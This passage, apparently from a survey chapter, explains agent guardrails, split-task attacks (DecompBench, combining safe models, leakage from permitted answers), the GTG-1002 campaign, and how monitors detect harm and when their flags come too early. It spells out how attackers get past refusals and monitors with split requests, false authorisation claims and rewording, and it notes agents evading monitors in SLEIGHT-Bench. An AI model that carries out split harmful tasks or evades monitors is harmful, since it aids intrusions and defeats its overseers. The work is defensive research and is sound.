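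For Qwen3-32B, this is a large gain with a moderate drawback. GPT-5.1 already refused most harmful tasks, so TRIAD raised that refusal rate by only four percentage points, while unnecessary refusals rose by almost ten. TRIAD helped GPT-5.1 more against instructions planted in tool results, where attack success fell from 27.4% to 11.4% and task completion rose slightly, from 70.4% to 72.8%. Kimi K2.5, the only one of these agents from 2026, gained more, with attack success falling from 60.2% to 7.7% and task completion rising from 57.7% to 75.1%. Before adding such a guard to a newer agent, a company should measure what the agent does without it.

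The checks also increased the average step time with Qwen3-32B from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, which would add about eight and a half minutes to a 100-step task.

### Predicting the state after an action

*DreamGuard* is much faster, at about 25 milliseconds per check, because it doesn't generate text. A small neural network keeps a numerical summary of the run and updates it at each step instead of rereading the whole history. Before an action runs, the network predicts what the summary will be afterwards and computes two scores from the prediction and the proposed action. The immediate-hazard score, h_t, estimates whether this action would cause harm directly. The accumulated-risk score, q_t, estimates whether the run is heading towards harm.

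The accumulated-risk score is trained on steps shortly before the first harmful action. The training target for a step d steps before that action is exp(−(d − 1)/ρ), up to a maximum distance, where ρ controls how fast the target declines with distance. If ρ were 2, the targets for the three steps before the harmful action would be 1, 0.61 and 0.37, from nearest to farthest.

Weak early signs are noisy, so *DreamGuard* smooths q_t in two ways, with a running average e_t that remembers old scores and an average w_t over the last few steps. It then combines the three signals by a weighted noisy-OR,

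S_t = 1 − (1 − a·h_t)(1 − b·e_t)(1 − c·w_t),

where a, b and c are the weights. If h_t reaches the blocking threshold, the verdict is "block". Otherwise, if S_t reaches the holding threshold, the verdict is "hold", and in all other cases it is "pass". S_t is not the probability of harm, because e_t and w_t come from the same scores and are far from independent.

Both thresholds come from past safe runs. For the holding threshold, the researchers take the highest S_t in each of n safe runs, sort these values from lowest to highest, and pick the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of false alarms. With 99 safe runs and α = 0.05, this is the 95th value. Because each run contributes only its maximum, a longer run is not allowed more false alarms.

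The network learned from one benchmark, SafetyDrift, whose runs become risky gradually. The researchers then applied it to three others with the same thresholds.

| Benchmark | Harmful runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (separate test runs) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| AgentSecurityBench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The SafetyDrift rates are consistent with one miss and one false alarm in a test set of only 27 harmful and 27 safe runs. The results on the other benchmarks are a better guide to how it would perform on a new company's agents, and on those benchmarks the thresholds no longer keep false alarms low. An operator would have to set new thresholds using its own safe runs.

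Detection also doesn't always come early. The guard stepped in before the first harmful action in 96.3% of the harmful runs on SafetyDrift, by 3.63 steps on average, but in 34.8% on ASSE-Security. In the other detected runs on ASSE-Security, it could still stop the harmful action itself but gave no advance warning. Predicting the next state seems to help, since without it false alarms on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4% and detection fell slightly.

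In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, *DreamGuard* reached a safety rate of 72.92% and a utility rate of 90.38%. Its safety rate was the highest of the guardrails compared, but more than a quarter of the unsafe cases still got past it. These figures can't be compared with TRIAD's because the two systems were given different tests. The more practical difference is that after an alarm, *DreamGuard* stops the action without suggesting another one, so the office agent would be told that its email was on hold but not that the report contained customer rows.

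### Revising the office plan

An "update" verdict on plan B would name the faults and leave the legitimate task in place. The comments might ask the agent to take the report's figures from the totals, confirm the partner's address, and keep the temporary copy until the report has gone out. The revised plan would be:

1. Read the columns of the customer table that the totals require.
2. Compute the totals.
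3. Write the report from the totals, with no customer rows.
4. Show the employee the report and the full address, and ask for confirmation.
5. Email the report to that address.
6. Delete the temporary copy.

A reviewer with the whole plan could request all three changes at once. TRIAD checks one action at a time, so it would raise them separately, at the report, the deletion and the email. Tri-Guard's performance here is also uncertain, because its training examples for "update" involve planted instructions rather than honest mistakes, and the test prompt instructed agents not to ask the user follow-up questions.

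Suppose that removing the rows and confirming the address cuts the email's probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.005, provided the employee reads the question carefully. Moving the deletion to the end preserves the copy in case the employee finds an error in step 4, but the deletion's probability of harm stays at 0.03 because the agent is still as likely to pick the wrong file. Noisy-OR for the plan falls from 0.097 to about 0.054, below the earlier threshold of 0.091, and the maximum falls from 0.05 to 0.03.

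These ratings apply only if the employee confirms the address the agent proposed. If the employee supplies a different one, the remaining steps need a new rating before the agent sends anything.

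## Harmful goals split into harmless-looking steps

A reviewer could correct plan B because the customer table, the report and the partner's address all appeared in one plan. A user with a harmful goal can ask for the parts separately, so no reviewer receives the whole plan.

Suppose a user makes k requests, q_1, …, q_k, and gets the results x_1, …, x_k. A result can be a written answer or a change that an agent makes to a file or database. Let C be whatever combines the results, and F the set of harmful outcomes. The requests form a split task if two conditions hold:

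- C(x_1, …, x_k) is in F, which means that the requests together achieve the harmful goal.
- No x_i is in F, and a reviewer who read q_i alone would have no reason to refuse it.

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use similar notation and call C the composer. The composer can be the user, another model or, when an agent does the work, the files and databases where its changes accumulate. They compare a split task to a harmless robotics project in which someone asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions seem to have little in common, but together the answers help to build one robot.

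A user who splits up a harmful task wants the harm, unlike the employee in Plan B, who only wanted a report even though the plan's ordinary-looking steps also led to a leak.

### Why a model may have nothing to refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but each request in a split harmful task is one that people also make for ordinary reasons. A model that receives only a single request q_i gets the same input from every user who sends it, so it can't answer the harmless users and refuse the others.

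Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask a certain question has a harmful goal. Under the threshold used earlier for single actions, refusing is the better choice only if answering a harmful request is at least 9,999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. A developer might accept that ratio for questions closely related to biological weapons, but is unlikely to for questions about exporting a database table.

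Checking a model's output doesn't catch a harmful task split into harmless-looking steps, because none of the answers is harmful on its own. A jailbreak, in which a user manipulates a model into producing something it should refuse, does end in a harmful answer that a filter could catch, even if it takes many messages.

### Combining a strong model with a weak one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied an adversary who has several models and chooses one for each request. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. The adversary gives the difficult part to a capable model with strong safeguards and the easy part to a weaker model that rarely refuses. This goes slightly beyond the definition above, because the weaker model does receive a harmful request. The capable model's developer is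 in the same position either way, because that model receives only harmless requests.

One experiment tested whether models could be used to write working code with a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded because it refused, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, mostly because it could not write the code. Together they succeeded 42.7% of the time. When either model did both parts of the divided work, it almost never succeeded, so the gain came from combining the two models.

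Mistral 7B paired with Claude 3 Opus showed the largest gain, succeeding 49.7% of the time compared with 24.3% for Mistral 7B alone. Mixtral 8x7B's success rate rose only from 25.3% to 31.3%. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that security professionals would have been better judges.

These models are now old, but the conditions the strategy depends on still exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, than from closed ones. According to *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), an adversary can also combine models during training and afterwards needs only the open one.

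### Harmful knowledge from permitted answers

A single well-guarded model can be enough if the goal is knowledge. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure what someone learns from a model's answers instead of whether any one answer breaks a rule. If p is the probability that the adversary gave the correct answer to a forbidden question beforehand, and p′ is the probability afterwards, the leakage is

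p′ × log(p′ / p).

The logarithm alone would give the same value for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by p′ makes the second rise count 100 times as much, which makes sense because someone who is 0.9% sure of an answer still knows almost nothing.

The experiment used multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. A guard model flagged every question when it was asked directly. A small model then asked a larger one related, permitted questions, while the guard filtered the larger model's inputs and outputs. With Mistral 7B as the small model, the average leakage in biology was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. The guard also raised fewer flags, 0.34 per attack instead of 1.15, in attacks of about six exchanges. Splitting leaked more in all four comparisons, although the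 difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. Answering multiple-choice questions correctly also falls far short of being able to cause harm.

#### The limit on filtering

Glukhov and colleagues also derive what a filter would have to do to guarantee safety. If it limits the expected leakage from any single exchange to ε, the total over k exchanges is at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. That term is zero under some conditions. In that case, a provider that wants to keep the total to at most 0.5 over ten exchanges can allow only 0.05 per exchange.

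Their example of such a filter returns the model's real answer with probability

t = ε / L,

where L is the largest expected leakage from any single answer, and returns a blank the rest of the time. If L is 0.5, then t is 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1, so nine answers in ten are blank. The filter can't tell who is asking, and harmless users lose nine-tenths of the value too.

A better filter could let harmless users learn more, but only up to a point. Under any filter that keeps to ε, a harmless user can provably learn at most ε plus an amount that depends mainly on how different the user's question is from the forbidden ones. Someone asking about bread recipes may lose nothing, but a doctor studying treatments for nerve agents needs much of the knowledge the filter has to withhold.

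The theorem can't be used to calculate how much usefulness real filters must lose, because nobody knows ε or L for an actual model, and L is a worst case over all questions. The bound over k exchanges also assumes that the filter treats each exchange separately, since a user can always open a new conversation. A provider that links requests could limit the total across them directly. An agent has to act on a system to do harm there, so its actions can also be blocked. For example, a check on data labels can stop an email containing customer rows even if nobody has recognised the user's goal.

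### Better models, more useful fragments

More capable models may make the problem worse. Liao and colleagues had one model split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions. Different models then answered the questions, and the same model that had split the goals combined each set of answers. Four language models judged which of two combined answers would help more with the harmful goal. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the judges tended to prefer answers from larger models. Nobody tested whether the instructions would work.

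The eight models answered 89.65% of the questions without any refusal. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.80% outright but partly refused 19.23%, the highest share of any model, and its combined answers remained competitive. A partial refusal may withhold one detail and still supply the rest. DeepSeek's model refused 11.07% outright, which left less to combine, and the judges rated its results as less harmful.

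They also offer a theoretical explanation. Let R be the probability that a model's answers combine into something harmful, and R* the same probability for answers drawn from the distribution that the training data implies. If Δ measures how far the model's answers depart from that distribution, then

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

As models improve, Δ shrinks and R must move closer to R*. If the training data already contains the pieces of a harmful plan, a better model is more likely to supply them. The theorem doesn't imply that R rises, since R could also approach R* from above. Its bound is also very loose for answers of realistic length, because Δ adds up over the whole answer. With an average departure of 0.01 per token (a word or part of a word), a 500-token answer has a Δ of 5. For five questions, the bound is then about 3.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ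 by more than 1. The comparison of real models is therefore better evidence than the theorem.

### DecompBench

Answers only inform a person, while an agent can carry out the harmful task itself. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built a benchmark called DecompBench to test how agents handle split tasks. It has four criteria for a valid task:

- The whole task is harmful.
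- It requires a sequence of dependent steps, so no single action completes it.
- Each subtask is harmless in isolation, and completing all of them achieves the harmful goal.
- The whole task is too difficult for a weak model without safeguards. Otherwise an adversary would have no reason to split it.

The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each a graph of steps and the data that passes between them. They filled in the templates with ordinary actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, to produce 253 tasks in eight categories: data theft, destruction of systems or data, tampering with audit records, harassment of individuals, unauthorised access, financial crime, social engineering, and attacks on software code. Tampering with audit records (24.5%) and financial crime (22.1%) make up almost half of the tasks. The average task has six subtasks.

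To check the third criterion, three guard models classified each of the 1,522 subtasks on its own, and labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of them harmless. One flag can interrupt a whole task, so if every flagged subtask belonged to a different task, the guards would have interrupted between 16% and 21% of the tasks.

Seven agents received each task in two forms. In the whole form, the agent got the harmful goal in one request. In the split form, it got the subtasks one at a time, and the researchers cleared the conversation history after each. The agent could build on earlier work only through the files and records it had left behind. This imitates an adversary who uses a different account for each subtask.

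A task counts as refused if the agent explicitly declines it or any of its subtasks. It counts as completed only if the final state passes every check, such as whether a particular row is in a database.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
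| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The first six agents refused nearly all the whole tasks, so they can evidently detect these goals when someone states them. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused far fewer of the whole tasks. A small Llama model with its safeguards removed refused nothing, yet it completed none of the whole tasks, which supports the fourth criterion.

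#### Why the remaining attempts failed

Execution errors caused 67.9% to 97.2% of agents' failures to complete split tasks, depending on the agent. Claude Opus 5 completed 42.7% of the tasks, refused 14.6% and made a mistake in the other 42.7%. Mistakes outnumbered refusals because the subtasks gave the agents little to refuse. A task also fails if any one of its steps fails, so an agent that gets each step right 94% of the time would complete about 69% of six-step tasks.

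The agents made ordinary mistakes, such as sending malformed commands, failing to find a table, or misreading a value saved by an earlier subtask. Misusing a service was the most common type of mistake for four of the seven agents. In 57% of GPT-5-mini's failures, the first mistake came in the last third of the sequence, after it had already carried out much of the harmful task.

Although newer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the small GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the agents' records, Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. Another possibility is that the newer agents sometimes held back without openly refusing, which the scoring would count as a mistake.

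#### What the benchmark leaves out

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused more split tasks than the other agents. DecompBench includes no harmless control tasks, so we can't tell whether these two agents detected the hidden goals or were more cautious in general and would refuse similar requests from honest users just as often.

The tests also had no monitor, so the results measure only what the agents' own training prevents. The services were test copies of real software, such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, filled with invented data, and simulated colleagues took part in 11.1% of the tasks. The researchers ran the four largest models only once. A language model did all or part of the judging for about a quarter of the checks, and its judgments matched one researcher's on 91% of a sample.

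The tasks were designed to be easy to split, which makes the effect larger than it would be for harmful tasks in general. On MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark whose tasks were not designed this way, splitting reduced GPT-5-mini's refusal rate from 46.0% to 24.4% and raised its completion rate from 32.6% to 48.5%.

Clearing the history probably matters a good deal too. In the planning benchmark by Chen and colleagues, one agent works through a whole case, and the best model handled nearly all the cases with a split goal. The average model did far worse, and the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. Still, an agent that can read the earlier requests has at least some evidence of the goal.

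### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

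The group built software around Claude Code that divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing passwords and extracting data. Anthropic reports that each task looked legitimate on its own. This software kept track of the attack and combined results from many sessions, so it is the composer in the definition above.

As well as splitting the task, the operators claimed to work for security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Without this false claim of authorisation, a request to test stolen passwords would hardly look harmless.

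Anthropic's brief explanation is that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. No person works at that speed, so the overall pattern could arouse suspicion even if the individual requests did not. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and authorities. By then some of the intrusions had succeeded.

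The main dispute is over how much Claude did alone. Anthropic estimates that it carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps such as moving from scanning to attack. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa doubts the 90% figure and describes a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions. She adds that existing automation could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI, also thinks the account is probably overstated. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Anthropic agrees that such attacks still need skilled people to be effective.

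These objections hardly affect the evidence for splitting. Ajao listed splitting among the details that seem believable, and Mitrokotsa considers it one of the main ways the group got past the safeguards. Claude also made mistakes like those in DecompBench, and worse ones. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

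### Cases since then

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It finds that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every type of actor the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage from finding targets to sorting stolen data.

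This is good evidence that attackers now hand whole sequences of work to agents. It is weaker evidence about split tasks, because the account of GTG-20006 describes how the group automated its work but not how it got past Claude's refusals. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. That finding has the same limitation, because an attacker can orchestrate many agents without hiding the purpose of any step.

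The September cases are the most notable ones the company found, and it stresses that they are not typical misuse. They therefore can't show how common split tasks are. Split tasks that aroused no suspicion would also be missing from the company's records.

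## Detecting a split task within one session

In DecompBench, each subtask went to an agent that had no memory of the earlier ones. If a user makes all the requests in one session, a monitor can read them together and may be able to infer the goal. To be useful, the monitor has to do this after the agent starts doing something harmful and before the agent finishes.

### Three choices in the design of a monitor

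Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by three choices:

- its view, meaning which messages it reads
- its cadence, meaning at which messages it gives a rating
- its scoring, meaning what it rates

The rating is a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the monitor raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold. Most of their monitors are general language models that follow a written prompt, so a few changed sentences can make the same model rate something different. These are the three main versions:

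| Monitor | Reads | Gives a rating at | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-message | the agent's latest message | each agent message | how harmful the action in that message is |
| Whole-conversation | everything so far | every message, including the user's | how malicious the tasks are when taken together |
| Action | everything so far | each agent message | how malicious the agent's current action is, given what came before |

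Suppose an agent writes that it will send a message to 40 addresses. The current-message monitor has little basis for telling a newsletter from a fraud. The whole-conversation monitor may already have raised a flag when the user asked the agent to send the message. The action monitor also reads the whole conversation but rates only what the agent does.

A fourth design, extract-and-evaluate, uses two model calls. The first picks out at least five quotations that bear on how suspicious the agent's behaviour is. The second scores the behaviour using only those quotations and the user's first message. This design follows earlier research in which monitors often did better with less to read.

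The choice of view and cadence also determines how much text the monitor reads. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 30 messages' worth of text, while one that rereads the whole conversation at every message reads 465 (1 + 2 + … + 30). Having the monitor reason at length before it answers adds computation but helps little. With the open model Gemma 4 as the monitor, step-by-step reasoning multiplied the text it generated by 49 to 80 and raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. With Qwen3.6, the AUC fell slightly.

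### The harm window

One of the benchmark's conversations, 72 messages long, shows why timing matters. A user leads an agent through a phishing attack on a company, one request at a time, with unrelated harmless requests in between. Counting from message 0, the attack has four stages:

1. Up to message 24, the agent prepares. It searches public pages, drafts an email that asks employees for their passwords, and opens an email account.
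2. At message 25, it announces that it will send the email to employees. This is its first harmful commitment.
3. Over the next 41 messages, it sends the emails, collects the passwords that come back, and logs in as an employee.
4. At message 67, it announces that it will send the company's financial data to the attacker, and the tool call in message 68 does so.

Pramod and colleagues call the first harmful commitment E and the first commitment to the overall goal O. The first tool call at or after O is O_exec. The harm window is the interval

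W = [E, O_exec],

which is [25, 68] in this conversation.

A flag at message 1 comes too early because the agent has only started to look for public information. A flag on the draft phishing email at message 14 also counts as too early, because the draft harms nobody until someone sends it and security teams write imitation phishing emails to train their own staff. A flag at message 71 comes too late because the data has already left.

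The window starts with something the agent does rather than something the user writes, so the definition also works for prompt injection. In those cases, the window usually contains two messages: the agent's agreement to follow the planted instruction and the tool call that carries it out. For split tasks, the median window is ten messages long and the longest is 60.

A flag inside the window can still be too late to prevent some of the harm. The phishing emails go out at message 32, but a flag at message 60 earns full credit even though the attacker already has the passwords. The measure shows only whether a monitor could have stopped the final goal, and a company would also want to prevent the harm done before then.

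### What the monitor should maximise

Let t* be the message at which the monitor first raises a flag. Only this flag counts, because in practice it would stop the run. The objective is to choose the monitor and its threshold so as to maximise

P(t* is in W | the run is harmful),

subject to

P(the monitor raises any flag | the run is harmless) ≤ 0.10.

Ordinary recall counts a harmful run as caught if the monitor flags it at any point, whether before, during or after the window. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but it can make the first flag come too early. Suppose a monitor gives the draft at message 14 a score of 4 and the announcement at message 25 a score of 8, the highest in the run. With a threshold of 7, the first flag falls inside the window. With a threshold of 4, it comes too early, and with a threshold of 9, the monitor doesn't flag the run at all.

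Pramod and colleagues don't report F1 because it depends on the share of runs that are harmful, which is far higher in a benchmark than in real traffic.

### How the monitors performed

The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic trajectories:

- 582 split tasks and 583 harmless tasks with several steps
- another 582 versions of the split tasks, with harmless requests inserted between the harmful ones
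- 1,644 conversations in which the agent starts on a split task and then refuses to continue
- 2,828 runs with an instruction planted in a tool result, which the agent follows in 1,881 and ignores in 947

The users' requests in the split tasks come from DecomposedHarm, an earlier collection that divides each harmful goal into three to 13 requests. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and invented the results of its tool calls. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations: 14 prompted language models and three guard models. The table gives the results for four of them, with Gemma 4 as the monitor and false positives capped at 10%. The percentages are of all harmful runs, including those the monitor never flagged.

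| Monitor | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: flagged at all | Split tasks: first flag in window | Prompt injection: AUC | Prompt injection: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 62% |
| Whole-conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | no usable threshold |
| Action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 95% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 90% |

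The main comparison also includes three monitors based on prompts from DecomposedHarm. Across all seven monitors, the AUC on split tasks was between 0.90 and 0.96, but the first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of the harmful runs. The monitors are good at distinguishing harmful conversations from harmless ones but much worse at identifying when the harm begins.

On prompt injection, the whole-conversation monitor did barely better than chance. Every run in that part of the benchmark contains a planted instruction, including the harmless runs in which the agent ignores it, and the instruction can raise the monitor's score either way. The whole-conversation monitor gave 63% of the harmless runs the maximum score of 10, so no threshold that flags anything could have a false positive rate below 63%. Changing the prompt to ask about the agent's current action raised the AUC on prompt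 injection from 0.521 to 0.985 and lowered the AUC on split tasks by 0.008. The current-action prompt is the better choice for a company that has to guard against both threats with one monitor.

The same pattern appeared when other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, were used as the monitor. For every model tested with all three main versions of the monitor, the whole-conversation version had the highest AUC on split tasks, and the action version had the most first flags in the window.

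In the Qwen3.5 family, going from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the share of harmful runs where the action monitor's first flag was well timed from 26% to 94% on injection, but only from 47% to 52% on split tasks. Split tasks are evidently hard less because of the model's limited ability than because it is unclear where preparation ends and harm begins.

### Why flags come too early

Nearly all the mistimed flags on split tasks came before the window. When the researchers set thresholds on separate data, each monitor they examined flagged at most 3% of harmful runs late.

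Of the 21 early flags that were read, seven from each of three monitors, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a forged document or looking up a target's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label marking the start of the harm was slightly late. One was plainly a mistake, because it flagged the agent for opening its own user's mailbox at the start.

Another problem for the whole-conversation monitor is that it rates the user's messages too. It often raises its first flag on the request that leads to the first harmful commitment, one message before the window opens. Counting only its scores on agent messages raised the share of harmful runs with a well-timed first flag from 17% to 41%, close to the action monitor's 43%. Opening the window four messages sooner raised this share to 58% for the action monitor and from 50% to 63% for extract-and-evaluate.

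How much of a problem an early flag is depends on how the system responds to it. If the system ends the session, a flag on a draft email will stop some people who had a good reason to write it. If it only watches the session more closely, or asks the user what the email is for, the same flag could be useful. The low harm window scores are based on the assumption that a flag blocks the run, so they understate how useful these monitors would be with a milder response.

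Inserting harmless requests between the harmful ones made little difference to detection. With Gemma 4, recall fell by one to five percentage points, and the share of harmful runs with a well-timed first flag changed by −5 to +3 points.

### Conversations in which the agent refuses

Agents sometimes refuse partway through a split task. To test how monitors handle this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful conversations up to a chosen point and had Gemma 4 add a refusal there. They did this at the first harmful commitment, at the commitment to the overall goal, and at a point in between. Each copy is identical to its original until the refusal, so any difference in their scores comes from what the agent does next.

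If the agent refuses the first harmful request, it never does anything harmful, so the researchers count any flag as a false positive. With most models, the monitors that rate actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, above the 10% cap. Almost all of these flags were for the preparation before the refusal.

The whole-conversation monitor flagged 82% to 99% of the conversations with nine of the ten models used to run it. Most of those models gave the refusal message an average score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10. When an agent declines because the requests look like fraud, it states that suspicion in its refusal, and a monitor that rates the intent of the conversation treats the statement as confirmation.

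Calling these flags false positives is debatable. The user in each conversation did have a harmful goal, and a provider might want to know about it even though this attempt failed. But the flag prevents nothing, and someone still has to review it. The share also depends on which message is labelled as the start of the harm. When the researchers later relabelled the conversations, the first harmful commitment moved in 294 of the 548, typically to three messages later. They did not rebuild the refusal tests with the new labels.

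### How far to trust the figures

The main results use whichever threshold gave the best timing on the test data while keeping false positives within the cap. A company would need a large set of labelled attacks to choose its threshold this way. The researchers therefore also set thresholds from a separate sample of 58 harmless conversations and repeated this with 500 random samples.

| Monitor | First flag in window, best threshold on test data | First flag in window, threshold from separate data |
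|---|---|---|
| Extract-and-evaluate | 50% | 36% |
| Action | 43% | 26% |
| Current-message | 33% | 33% |
| Whole-conversation | 17% | 4% |

With the more realistic thresholds, the action monitor's timing on split tasks was worse than the simple current-message monitor's, although it still detected more of the harmful runs. Its advantage on prompt injection barely changed. The main reason to rate actions is therefore that doing so works against both threats. The evidence that it improves timing on split tasks is weak.

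Allowing a false positive rate of 10% is also lenient. At 2%, five of the six combinations of main monitor and threat had no usable threshold with Gemma 4, because too many harmless runs received the maximum score.

One model wrote every agent reply and tool result in the data, so monitors may rely on habits of that model that real agents don't share. Claude Opus 5 labelled the first harmful commitment in each split task. When GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of the conversations, it chose the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all. This makes any score that depends on the exact start of the window less certain.

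None of the main tests includes a user who adapts to the monitor. In a small additional study, a model had up to five attempts per conversation to reword the text around the agent's actions, but could not change the actions themselves. It got at most five of 40 conversations past a monitor while preserving the harm, and at most one of 40 past the action monitor set to the 10% cap. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks in which the agent itself tries to evade the monitor. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of those attacks in all ten trials, at a false positive rate of 1%.

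### Guard models

Guard models are an alternative to prompting a general model. On the original split tasks, Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.91 with its standard harm categories and 0.93 with the benchmark's own policy. With that policy, its first flag fell inside the window in 46% of the harmful runs, the same share as for the action monitor on those tasks. Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.90, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 27% of the harmful runs.

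On prompt injection, the AUC fell to 0.80 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.63 for Qwen3Guard. These guards check text against categories of harmful content, and none of the categories covers an agent that acts on an instruction its user never gave. Sending a payment is not harmful content, even if the user didn't ask for it. Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's policy made no difference here.

Newer guards are designed for agents. StepGuard, for example, rates both single steps and complete trajectories. Pramod and colleagues describe AgentDoG as classifying a whole trajectory by the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the consequence. Because it includes the source, this classification should suit prompt injection better than a list of harmful topics. But a label for the whole trajectory doesn't show when the harm began, so such a guard would have to run repeatedly on the unfinished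 trajectory to stop any harm.

However, specialised training may not be an advantage. On TraceSafe-Bench, a test of guards on sequences of tool calls, general-purpose models did better than specialised guards, and larger models were not consistently more accurate. The TraceSafe researchers attribute performance mostly to how well a model reads the structured text of tool calls. Pramod and colleagues found little sign of this in their data. Giving the guards each message as a separate turn, which should make a trajectory easier to read, changed the AUC by at most 0.019. They think the problem is what the guards look for. Pramod and colleagues did not test AgentDoG, and TraceSafe-Bench does not score timing, so neither study shows whether a guard trained on trajectories would time its flags better.

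### Conversational Risk Accumulation

A system can also compute a few numbers from the conversation and track how they change. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses the term Conversational Risk Accumulation for conversations that become unsafe although no single exchange looks risky. Its score for them combines three signals.

The drift signal, S_1, measures how far the conversation has moved from its starting point. A small model turns the user's original intent and a summary of the current state into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, e_0 and e_t. The signal is one minus their cosine similarity,

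S_1 = 1 − cos(e_0, e_t),

so it is 0 when the two have the same meaning and grows as they diverge.

The accumulation signal, S_2, measures how much the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. Each type of fact has a sensitivity weight of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 or 0.35, from public to restricted. If w_k is the total weight of the facts disclosed about item k, w_k^max the most it could be, and a_k the share of its listed facts disclosed so far, then

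S_2 = Σ w_k a_k² / Σ w_k^max.

Suppose the conversation concerns one person with four listed facts, one at each sensitivity level. After the two least sensitive facts, S_2 is 0.15 × 0.5² / 0.70, or about 0.05. The third fact raises it to 0.28 and the fourth to 1. Squaring the share makes the signal rise fastest as the profile nears completion, when facts that are harmless separately are most likely to identify someone together.

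The compliance signal, S_3, measures whether the model is refusing less often. It is the slope of the refusal rate over the last six turns with the sign reversed, so it is positive when refusals decline. After rescaling the drift and compliance signals to lie between 0 and 1, Mishra and colleagues add the three with default weights:

CRA = 0.35 S_1 + 0.45 S_2 + 0.20 S_3.

#### How well the score works

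The first test used 1,200 synthetic conversations, each with eight user messages. Half were harmful, and half were harmless conversations on matching topics. The harmful ones came in three types: split questions, gradual pressure on the model to comply, and slow collection of facts about a target. On the 240 conversations held back for testing, the score had an AUC of 0.598, and a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful conversations also flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

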